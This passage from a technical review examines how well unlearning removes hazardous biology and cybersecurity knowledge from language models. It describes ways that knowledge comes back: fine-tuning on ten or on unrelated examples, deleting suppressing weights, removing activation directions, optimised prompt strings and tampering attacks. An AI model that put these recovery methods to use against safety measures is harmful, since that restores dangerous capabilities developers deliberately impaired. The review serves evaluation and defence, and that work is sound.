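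Step-by-step hints helped much more. With them, two of the three models recovered every algorithm at least once. No model recovered KMP, a text-search method Yang had suggested as a test case, without a hint, but step-by-step hints raised its success rate to between 31% and 86%, depending on the model. These models regained abilities much more reliably by reading the steps than by reasoning them out.

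Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as approximate upper bounds, because unlearning may have left some of the knowledge in place. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the bounds don't apply to stronger ones. Some failures may be due more to a missing cue than to missing knowledge. Preventing a model from writing the algorithm's name, without any unlearning, cut recovery by 19% to 39%. A true success rate of about 2% is also compatible with zero successes in 128 attempts, and would be enough for an attacker who can run thousands of attempts.

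No one seems to have directly tested whether language models can deduce dangerous knowledge without being given any documents. Such a test would use models trained on filtered data, so that recall isn't mistaken for deduction, and would vary their size and thinking time. The closest result on size is from Maiwald and colleagues, whose larger protein models were better at predicting viral mutations despite not being trained on any viral proteins, but those models do not reason in words.

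### What a model cannot work out

Defenders of removal can reply that some facts cannot be derived. Shumailov and colleagues' own scheme includes axioms that a model has to be given. A model cannot deduce the year a lighthouse was built, and much of biology consists of facts that someone had to measure. If a filter removed those facts, the model could not recover them by reasoning, but it could still read them if they were in its prompt or in anything it could search.

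A model may be able to rediscover other knowledge, but only slowly. Without hints, Gemma reinvented Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of links that connects a group of points, in 3.1% of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 47% of the time, and 100 attempts about 96%. A computer can run and check 100 programs quickly, but 100 laboratory attempts that took a week each would take almost two years.

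The practical know-how needed to build a weapon is often unwritten, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax suggests. This is a real obstacle, but it does little to support removing the capability from a model, because someone using an intact model would face it too.

### Where the argument fits best

The pessimistic position fits software exploitation best. Exploitation requires ordinary programming knowledge that developers want to keep, much of the other information needed is in public documentation, and a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt worked. An agent can also do most of the work itself. The position probably fits persuasion too, since Roger counts persuasion strategies among the things a model could work out again, although it is harder to check whether persuasion worked.

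The position fits biological weapons less well, because they depend more on measured facts, slow experiments and manual skill. It still applies when the user of an open-weight model can supply the relevant papers. It applies least to arbitrary, unpublished details that a model could not look up or easily deduce, such as the exact settings of a developer's monitoring system.

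## Measuring how impaired a model is

Most of the evidence so far consists of scores on WMDP. Under the standard scoring method, the model's answer to a question is whichever of the four lettered options it gives the highest probability. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) both take lower accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning. It often is, but accuracy also falls when a model stops choosing sensibly between the options or gets worse at everything.

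In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) examined a version of Zephyr-7B trained with NPO to unlearn dangerous biology. It scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions, about what guessing would give. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options, it wrote gibberish. Nobody could have got useful biology out of this model as it stood, but the 26% score doesn't show how much biology it had lost.

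A lower score is good evidence that a model has lost an ability if the questions required that ability, the model still answers coherently, its scores on other subjects have stayed about the same, and the drop persists when someone tries hard to elicit the ability. Even then, as Yoon and colleagues point out, low accuracy does not show that the model matches one retrained without the material, but a claim of impairment doesn't require the two to match.

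### Correcting for guesses

A drop from 70% to 30% on a four-choice test is larger than it looks, because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. The following measure corrects for this:

impairment = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

An impairment of 0% means the score has not changed, and 100% means the model does no better than guessing. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, an impairment of 84%. Anthropic's figure of 33% for data filtering is calculated the same way. Because the measure describes only performance, it can be high even when a model's weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* achieved an impairment of 92% in cybersecurity without changing any weights.

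The correction makes models with different starting scores comparable, but it is unreliable for models that start near chance. A one-point error in the later score shifts the result by about 2 percentage points for a model that started at 73.2%, and by more than 11 points for Anthropic's model, which started at 33.7%.

An impairment above 100% is a warning sign because it means the model scores below chance. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 73.2% to 15%, an impairment of 121%. Random guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would score below 22% less than 1% of the time, so this model is systematically avoiding the right answers. The model may still contain the knowledge needed to identify them, in which case a user could pick the option it rates lowest. It may also just be avoiding long options. The longest option is correct in 46% of these questions, so a model that avoided it and chose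 at random among the other three would score about 18%.

The score to use as the floor is also open to argument. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had people rate 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and they judged that 20 were not about dangerous knowledge. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge could still answer those 20. If it got 58% of them right, as the original model did on the whole test, and guessed on the other 108, it would score 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%, which is what the paper's method achieved. The drop from 58% to 37% is therefore an impairment of 64%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether the floor is 25% (random guessing), 30% or 37%.

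### Questions that models can answer without the question

O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. At least one of them can't have memorised the answers, because its training data ended before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions on which all three models picked the right option, leaving 868 that they call robust.

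The version of the test on which their filtered models scored close to chance, known as cloze, never shows the model the options side by side. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with the option "all of the above". The impairment of one filtered model, relative to the unfiltered one, depends heavily on which questions count:

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Impairment |
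|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273, multiple choice | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| The 405 set aside | 73.3% | 56.8% | 34% |
| The 868 robust ones | 43.2% | 33.9% | 51% |
| 1,076 in cloze form | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

This model has lost almost everything that WMDP measures according to the cloze test, but less than half according to the usual test. The cloze result probably reflects stored facts more accurately, because a model that can compare options can rule some out by their style. O'Brien and colleagues also disturbed the filtered models' activations to bring out hidden knowledge. This raised their multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, and the researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple choice. They also tested whether the filtered model was simply not used to the format, but further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised both models'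 scores by only about two points.

However, filtering lowered the score on the 405 questions by more than 16 points, so answering them isn't pure guesswork. Knowing some biology must help a model spot a true statement among false ones, even without seeing the question.

Better guessing can also be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attempt to restore a model's lost knowledge. Among the 21 on which accuracy rose, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from the model regaining a habit of choosing the longest, most detailed option.

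The cybersecurity section is also a weak test of whether unlearning removed particular texts. *SHRED* (2026) estimates that the forget set that comes with WMDP could have taught the answers to only 10–15% of the section's questions. The paper searched the forget set for words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Of five cybersecurity matches inspected by hand, four were coincidences. In one, the question asked what a short program would output, and the forget set merely contained the word "checksum".

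That estimate is based on only five examples, and *SHRED* may be biased toward finding faults, since its own method lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. But the estimate matters for methods like RMU, which lower the score far more than removing the forget set could explain, so they must be impairing the model across the whole field. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants the model to be worse at hacking, but the low score is then no evidence that the texts in the forget set are gone.

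### What an average hides

The RMU version of one Llama model scored 28.1% on WMDP's biology questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it still knew about 53 of the 1,273 answers, with a margin of error from roughly 10 to 95. The score doesn't show which ones. They could be scattered trivia or cover most of what a person needs for one particular pathogen. WMDP sorts its biology questions into six categories, so developers could at least report a score for each.

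*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) measures whether a model could rebuild a forgotten fact from others that it still has. It looks for chains of supporting facts and rates each chain by its weakest link, so losing one fact breaks the chain. Moderate forgetting can therefore break most chains. If a chain needs five facts and each survives independently with a probability of 50%, the whole chain survives only 3% of the time. But an attacker needs only one intact chain, and with 20 separate chains, the probability that at least one survives is 47%.

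### One answer and the best of many

Standard tests usually take the model's single most probable answer. Deployed models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so an unlikely answer sometimes comes out, and users can ask again. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k. They score each answer from 0, if it reveals nothing, to 1, if it fully reveals the forgotten fact, and take the expected value of the best score among k answers:

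leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)

If each answer independently reveals a fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fact that appears in 1% of answers will appear at least once in 128 answers about 72% of the time.

The measure was applied to a small Llama model that had been trained on TOFU's invented authors and then made to unlearn some of them. In the impairment columns below, the score of a model never trained on those authors replaces the chance score.

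| Model | One answer | Best of 128 | Impairment, one answer | Impairment, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0% | 0% |
| Never saw the authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 23% | 19% |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 69% | 53% |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 241% | 320% |

The model never trained on the authors still "leaked" 62% of the time when given 128 tries, because some details are easy to guess. NPO's 0.745 therefore looks much worse than it is. Its impairment does shrink with repeated sampling, but only from 69% to 53%.

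RULE, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, collects the answers that still leak during unlearning, adds them to the forget set and continues unlearning. The resulting model gives the right answer far less often than a model that knows nothing, so it has learned to avoid that answer. A multiple-choice score below chance is a warning sign for the same reason. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat the near-zero leakage as a success, and for a hosted model it may be one.

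Repeated sampling makes little sense for multiple choice, because random guessing with 16 tries at a four-choice question hits the right answer at least once 99% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an RMU model's best-of-many score on WMDP rises with the number of tries, but part of that rise may be luck. Their free-answer results are better evidence, since leakage scored by an automated judge also increased with the number of samples.

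The best of many answers matters more when the user can tell which one is best, which is much easier with software than with laboratory protocols.

### Five instruments

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to test whether a capability has been removed. Other kinds of test also have weaknesses.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it misses |
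|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model can recognise a fact, cheaply and over thousands of questions | Guessing from the options, and knowledge in a model that no longer follows the format |
| Free answers | Whether the model produces the fact unprompted | Rare answers, unless someone samples many; knowledge behind a refusal |
| Graded reasoning | Whether the model has sound reasons for its answer | Errors that the grader shares or can't see |
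| Readings of activations | Whether information about the answer is present while the model runs | Facts in the weights that the model does not retrieve |
| Long practical tasks | Whether the model can still get something done | Every route to harm that the chosen tasks leave out |

Free-form answers can reveal knowledge that multiple-choice tests miss. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model could choose the wrong option and still give away hazardous information in its explanation. But free-form answers are hard to score. Counting the words an answer shares with the correct one can give a high score to a fluent sentence that gets the only important detail wrong. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore had another language model grade WMDP answers from 1 to 3, though such a judge can also be wrong, particularly about specialist biology.

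Researchers read a model's activations by training a probe. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trained one on half of the WMDP questions to predict the right letter from the model's output scores, and treated 25% accuracy as the sign of successful unlearning. Li and colleagues' probes on Zephyr scored close to 25%, but others later recovered the knowledge with prompts. A probe can presumably also overstate what a model knows, by learning that long options tend to be right.

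Practical tasks come closest to what defenders care about. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP does not test tool use or image interpretation, both of which real biological work may require. An agent that scores much lower on a quiz after its capabilities are impaired might compensate by looking things up, or it might fail as small errors pile up, and only testing it on a long task would show which. Li and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because end-to-end tests are private and narrow, and a model that fails at a few specific attacks may still manage others. A failure is also hard to interpret unless the original model succeeds at the same task. Trials with human users measure uplift directly.

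### Tests that teach, and tests that flatter

A serious test tries to restore the lost ability, but the attempt may give the model new information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that search for a string of about 100 tokens to place before every question. They calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits and that 55% of the answers to WMDP's biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

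To see whether this could happen, they trained a copy of a small Llama model to memorise the biology test, then used that copy to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. That model had not been through unlearning, so a prompt can raise a model's score even when there is no removed knowledge to recover. The string might have supplied facts, or it might have taught the model a trick, such as preferring long options. In another experiment, an optimised prompt almost restored an unlearned model's accuracy when the model had to pick a letter, but barely helped when they scored the text of the answers.

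Training can mislead in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have already known about them. After the training, it did much better on questions it had not seen, so the questions must contain patterns that give answers away. The held-out fact test has the same weakness unless researchers also run it on a model that never learned the facts, as Deeb and Roger did for their invented birth years.

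Feng and colleagues propose that recovery tests add as little information as possible and that evaluators test the kinds of use they expect, including open-ended answers. These two aims conflict, because someone who can download a model will not limit how much new information they give it. Anyone defending an open-weight model therefore also needs to know what happens when an attacker supplies a lot of new information.

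Other flaws make unlearning look better than it is. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks brought back supposedly forgotten information or revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than reported. Benchmarks were especially fragile when a question linked something to forget with something to keep, and such links are common in biology. *FAME* (2025) describes a later benchmark, BLUR, which lets the forget and retain sets overlap because of this fragility.

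According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, so an English test can miss what the model would output in French.

More metrics help only if they measure different things. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues for measuring how much the model has forgotten, whether small changes to the prompt bring it back, and how much general ability remains, because no single score captures all three. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses four common metrics but cautions that they all rely on plain questions, so none measures what a determined user could extract. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that the lack of a shared standard makes studies hard to compare.

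### Six versions of one model

In 2026 a participant in an AI safety course applied several of these instruments to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that other groups had trained to unlearn dangerous biology. One version used RMU, one used NPO, one used gradient difference, and one used IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. The other two combined ILU, a technique meant to make unlearning survive later training, with RMU in one case and NPO in the other.

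The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions, and the impairment figures use this as the starting score. The project trained each version of the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it again. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so any biology knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

| Version | WMDP biology, before → after mathematics | Impairment | MMLU |
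|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 94% → 8% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 81% → 32% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 96% → 50% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 95% → 60% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 97% → 40% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 79% → 68% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

Before the mathematics training, RMU looked like one of the best methods. Afterwards, almost none of its effect remained. The RMU model's MMLU score had fallen slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the change. A general improvement can explain the change in the gradient difference model, which began at chance on MMLU. That model had lost practically all its capabilities, so its impairment of 97% had little to do with biology in particular.

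IDK-AP held up best, but it had also lost more general ability than either RMU version. If the original model scored about 65% on MMLU, as the best-preserved version did, the same formula puts IDK-AP's impairment in general knowledge at about 45% before the mathematics training and 60% after it. Its impairment in biology was 68%, so very little of that was specific to the dangerous subject.

The project also tried to undo the unlearning without any training, by removing from the activations the direction in which unlearning had shifted them. This raised RMU from 28.0% to 53.9% and NPO from 26.6% to 56.4%, with MMLU unchanged. IDK-AP rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%. Finding the direction requires the original model, and anyone who has that doesn't need the impaired copy, so the method is a way to measure what remains rather than a realistic attack.

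But a better score did not always mean the knowledge was back. The project read the two RMU versions' responses to questions they got right only after this change to their activations. The reasoning supported only 40% of the answers from plain RMU and 47% of those from RMU with ILU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, made no sense or was unrelated to it. The NPO version wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its gain of almost 30 points is hard to count as recovered knowledge.

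Some of this incoherence was already present. On questions that the RMU version had answered correctly both before and after, only 63% of its answers had sound reasoning. For the original model, about 7% of explanations contradicted the answer. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstated what these models had recovered and failed to detect damage that unlearning had done to their reasoning.

WMDP also failed to detect a change in behaviour. The original model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, and the IDK-AP version refused none. A developer who tested only with WMDP could have released a model that had less knowledge of biology but no longer refused harmful requests.

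These results all come from one person's course project, which used one old, small model and one unrelated training dataset. The reasoning percentages are consistent with only about 30 answers per group, in which case the true rate behind the 40% could easily be 25% or 55%. The recovery after RMU is much better supported, since it rests on more than a thousand questions and agrees with earlier work.

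### The least that would justify "impaired"

A developer who calls a model impaired in a dangerous subject should be able to show, for both the original and the altered model:

1. accuracy on questions that models cannot answer from the options alone, corrected for guessing and broken down by topic;
2. free answers to the same questions, with many samples per question and a check of the reasoning, compared where possible with a model that never learned the subject;
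3. scores on general knowledge and on whether the model still writes coherently;
4. results on at least one long practical task in the subject, or a harmless stand-in for it, that the original can complete.

The developer should then repeat these measurements after the strongest recovery attempt the expected user could make, and report the lowest impairment. If the model is hosted and users can't fine-tune it, the attempt consists of prompting and repeated sampling. If the weights are open, the attempt has to include further training, and the developer should train the original model the same way to keep the comparison fair.

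Without the practical task, the developer could still make the narrower claim that the model's knowledge is impaired. Among the six Llama versions, RMU with ILU comes closest to supporting even that. After the mathematics training, it was still 32% impaired in biology, and its MMLU score was as high as plain RMU's. The project did not sample this version's answers repeatedly or give it a practical task.

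## Whether impairment survives further training

Training on school mathematics problems undid almost all of RMU's effect on one version of Llama, although the problems contained no biology. People often fine-tune models, for example to answer questions about a product or to write in another language, so they can undo an impairment without meaning to. An attacker can also choose the training text and try different settings until the ability returns.

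### Why a small change can undo unlearning

A model learns biology throughout pretraining, from an enormous amount of text, but unlearning is brief. Sondej and Yang used CIR to unlearn 112 biology facts in about four minutes on one processor. If the knowledge is still in the weights after unlearning, further training only has to reverse the change that keeps it from reaching the output, rather than teach it again.

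That change can be very small. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that 0.9% of Zephyr-7B's weights accounted for much of the drop in its biology score after RMU. Deleting those weights raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 54.0%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Deleting weights doesn't teach a model biology, so the knowledge behind that gain must have remained in the rest of the model after unlearning.

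The suppressing neurons that Yang and colleagues found show how further training could undo an impairment. If one neuron adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 4, later training that halves the suppression raises the total from 1 to 3 without changing the first neuron. If unlearning has also damaged general abilities, training on text about almost any subject might weaken the suppression.

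### Durability as a cost

No method can rule out relearning, since even a model that has never seen a subject can learn it. The useful measure of durability is therefore what it costs to get the ability back. The cost includes the data someone has to collect, the computing time to train on it, and the skill to choose data and settings that work. Two formulas make the comparison precise:

share regained = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

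relative recovery cost = cost of regaining that share / cost of bringing a model that never learned the subject to the same score

Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning and 30% afterwards, and retraining on 500 examples raises its score to 58%. It has regained 28 of the 35 lost points, or 80%. If a model trained on filtered data needs 50,000 examples to reach 58%, the unlearned model needed only 1% as many, so most of the recovered capability was probably still in its weights. A figure near 100% would mean that the unlearned model was no easier to train than one that had never been trained on the subject.

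The relative cost helps show whether unlearning removed anything, but an attacker pays the absolute cost. Overcoming a perfect data filter has a relative cost of 100% by definition, but it may still be cheap for someone who already has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of overcoming the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* below $100.

Any measurement of the resources needed to restore an impaired capability is also only an upper limit, because someone may find a more efficient method. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA restored forgotten content faster and more completely, with far fewer resources. A developer who had tested only ordinary fine-tuning would have overestimated the resources needed.

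The amount of further training an attacker needs also depends on how much of the ability they want to restore. Half of it might return after ten examples and the rest only after thousands, so a developer should report the amount of training needed for several levels of recovery.

### The findings of 2024

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned three altered versions of Zephyr on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes hazardous material. Two versions had undergone unlearning. The third, included for comparison, had been trained to refuse hazardous questions through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. The scores below are for the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

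| Method | Before retraining | After ten examples | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

General knowledge fell by less than two points on MMLU, and training on 1,000 examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated restored all three versions completely. "Neighbouring" might be more accurate, since a retain set can include general biology. Either way, ten examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about pathogens. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not caught up after 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. Differences between the models and tests are probably too small to explain so large a gap.

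RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, although it was intended to be stronger. NPO was harder to undo than refusal training here, and Yoon and colleagues later found refusal training much more fragile than the unlearning methods they tested. Whether unlearning outlasts refusal training seems to depend on the unlearning method and the retraining text, so unlearning has no general advantage in durability.

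In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues reported a similar weakness. According to Yoon and colleagues, Hu's team trained a model to forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions that contained only generic facts, such as Harry's date of birth. The model then reproduced the passage. Nobody could work out its exact wording from such facts, so the wording must have stayed in the weights.

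These results apply to the methods of 2024. Several groups have reproduced RMU's weakness on different models. Newer methods are designed to make recovery harder.

### Methods designed to last

Sondej and colleagues found that their method, MUDMAN, which changes a weight only when the change doesn't hurt performance on the retain set, outperformed the earlier method TAR by 40%. They had removed TAR's first stage to make the comparison cleaner, so the figure doesn't measure MUDMAN's advantage over the full version of TAR. They tested three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. To measure lasting damage to biology knowledge, they retrained the models on the same molecular biology texts they had used for unlearning. This is a demanding test, but because the texts also teach biology, it can't distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge the models relearned.

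Sondej and colleagues also tried to unlearn the ability to write Python, in one of the few durability tests on a skill. Masking individual weights accounted for most of the improvement there too. Sondej and Yang later found that when they used this kind of masking to unlearn the capital of France, the damage to a fact about Spain was 33% as large as the intended effect. Filtering whole rows and columns of weights reduced that to 5%, which led them to CIR.

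Sondej and Yang compared their method, CIR, with gradient difference and circuit breaking on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They retrained each model for 100 passes through 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR at 0.1% side damage on Wikipedia text but allowed the older methods 3%, because none of those had lowered accuracy by more than one point under the stricter limit. Even so, they report that CIR's reduction in accuracy, measured after retraining, was 80 times that of the best older method in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity.

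These multiples are much less informative than they look. In another version of the abstract, Sondej and Yang report multiples of 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity. When the older method barely lowers accuracy, a small difference in its result changes the multiple a lot. If CIR lowers accuracy by 32 points, a 0.4-point drop from the older method gives a multiple of 80, and a 1-point drop gives 32. The test sets were also small. The biology set was a fifth of 112 facts, or about 22 questions, so a single question can move the score by more than four points.

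Tests by other groups give more useful figures. Xiao and colleagues applied the held-out fact test to several combinations of methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They had found that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change from unlearning along the directions in which activations vary most, so MCU subtracts the average activation and the largest principal components before computing the unlearning loss. Unlearning then acts mainly on the remaining, minor directions. CIR makes a similar subtraction later, when it computes the change to the weights, so a developer can use both.

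In the table, "lasting impairment" is the impairment that remains after retraining, corrected for guessing.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after retraining | Lasting impairment | WMDP biology, before → after retraining | Lasting impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 9% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 36% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 22% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 42% |
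| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 44% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 63% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 6% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 13% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 63% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 88% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 80% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 96% |

CIR's benefit depends heavily on the loss it is combined with. Most of the impairment lasted with MLP breaking, which Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, but most of it disappeared with RMU. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR did little, as cybersecurity accuracy went back up to 53.9%. Accuracy after MLP breaking with CIR was 20.2%, which is below chance, so part of the later rise could come from the model no longer avoiding the right answers rather than regaining the capability.

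Xiao and colleagues tested whether the largest components matter by removing the same number of middle-ranked or random ones instead. The cybersecurity score after retraining was 31.6% when they removed the largest components, but 36.9% with middle-ranked ones and 37.6% with random ones, about the same as with no removal. This is good evidence for their explanation. The method is sensitive to details, though. When they gave the average activation no special treatment, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than CIR without MCU. MCU also helped on a Gemma and a Qwen model of similar size.

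*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second outside test and introduces FDCU, a method that blocks changes to weights that did not originally support the unwanted answer, so that they can't turn into suppressors. On another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised the biology score only from 32.4% to 33.4% after CIR, compared with 37.6% to 52.4% after gradient ascent. The score also rose little after Yang and colleagues' penalty against masking neurons (33.5% to 35.2%) and after FDCU (31.9% to 32.5%). The retraining was fairly light, with three passes through the data and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so a determined attacker might have regained more.

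Two outside groups have confirmed that impairment from CIR lasts longer than impairment from older methods, at least with a suitable loss, though neither reproduced the multiples originally reported. Both groups were building on CIR, so neither set out to undo its effects. The figures for MUDMAN, MCU and FDCU come from their creators' own tests. None of these tests compares the training needed to recover the capability with the training needed to teach it to a model that never learned the subject.

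### Which text brings an ability back

An attacker may not need text about the dangerous subject to restore a model's impaired capability. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that retraining works best with text on closely related topics. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that the comparison was uneven, because the larger sets of text had produced more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry.

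They propose that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. Their measure of similarity between two strings counts the fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer string

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

Yoon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to unlearn ten fictional authors from TOFU. They then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining the model on either other questions about the same authors or questions asking for different authors' full names. The questions about different authors were closer in form to the target questions (average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.23), and retraining on them consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the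 same authors recovered no names, while retraining on questions about different authors recovered names within a few updates.

The names probably returned because unlearning had suppressed the wording around them more than the names themselves. The answers that gave authors' full names shared similar wording, such as "The full name of the author is". Training on similar wording with other names made that wording likely again, which also restored the forgotten names. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many different ways before unlearning, the names did not return in the runs with 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember.

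Rewording the forget set takes little effort, so developers might as well do it. But TOFU is unusually repetitive, and scientific papers do not share one sentence pattern, so the effect may be weaker for biology. On WMDP, the sets of text that Yoon and colleagues compared differed little in structural similarity, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.22. Wording also can't be the whole explanation, because training on school mathematics restored the performance lost to RMU, even though school mathematics looks nothing like a question about viruses. A shared sentence pattern may be one example of the general machinery that unlearning damages and later training repairs.

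### What happens under stronger attacks

Researchers often test their own defences too gently. According to a 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, researchers often claim that their tampering defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but tests by other groups have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite this gap as a reason for a shared test. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find the most damaging settings.

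TamperBench measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, not whether they had lost dangerous knowledge, so its results are not direct evidence about CIR or data filtering. They do show how much a careful search for settings can change the result. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies. To exclude attacks that broke the model, Hossain and colleagues counted only those that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one Qwen model became very compliant while its score on that test fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it a poor helper for an attacker.

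TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the clearest improvement among the published defences. It also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. MUDMAN's 40% gain was measured against a version of TAR, so it is a gain over a weak baseline.

Some defences made attacks harder. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, Booster left the score at 0.82 or higher. Booster therefore protects against an accident or a limited attempt, but an attacker can get past it with more training steps and more harmful data.

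### Hosted and open-weight models

Users can't further train a hosted model if the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning. The provider can still accidentally undo an impairment in a later update, so it should apply unlearning after all other training, or at least retest the model before release.

A fine-tuning service is harder to protect. The provider can inspect the customer's data, limit the amount of training, and test or repair the finished model before the customer uses it. But a limit on the number of examples would not have protected RMU, which lost most of its effect after training on ten. Yoon and colleagues point out that a filter for sensitive topics would miss harmless-looking text with a similar structure, while rejecting all such text would annoy ordinary customers. Testing the finished model is probably the better safeguard, since the provider doesn't have to guess which data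 will bring the ability back.

With open weights, the developer can't inspect the data used for further training or test the resulting model, so the protection has to be in the weights from the start. The ability may also need to be restored only once, because a skilled person can publish the recovered model for everyone else to download. A developer should therefore judge durability by how hard it is for a well-equipped expert to restore the ability, even if most users could never do it themselves. Recovery is likely to get easier after release as hardware and attacks improve, and the developer can't strengthen the copies people already have.

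### A shallow loss that lasts

Before retraining, plain RMU looked slightly better than RMU with CIR and MCU in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity test, scoring 28.7% compared with 31.7% (lower is better). After retraining, it was 11 points worse. Yoon and colleagues saw something similar with SCRUB, another unlearning method. It suppressed authors' names earlier than gradient ascent or NPO did, but similarly worded questions could restore them completely.

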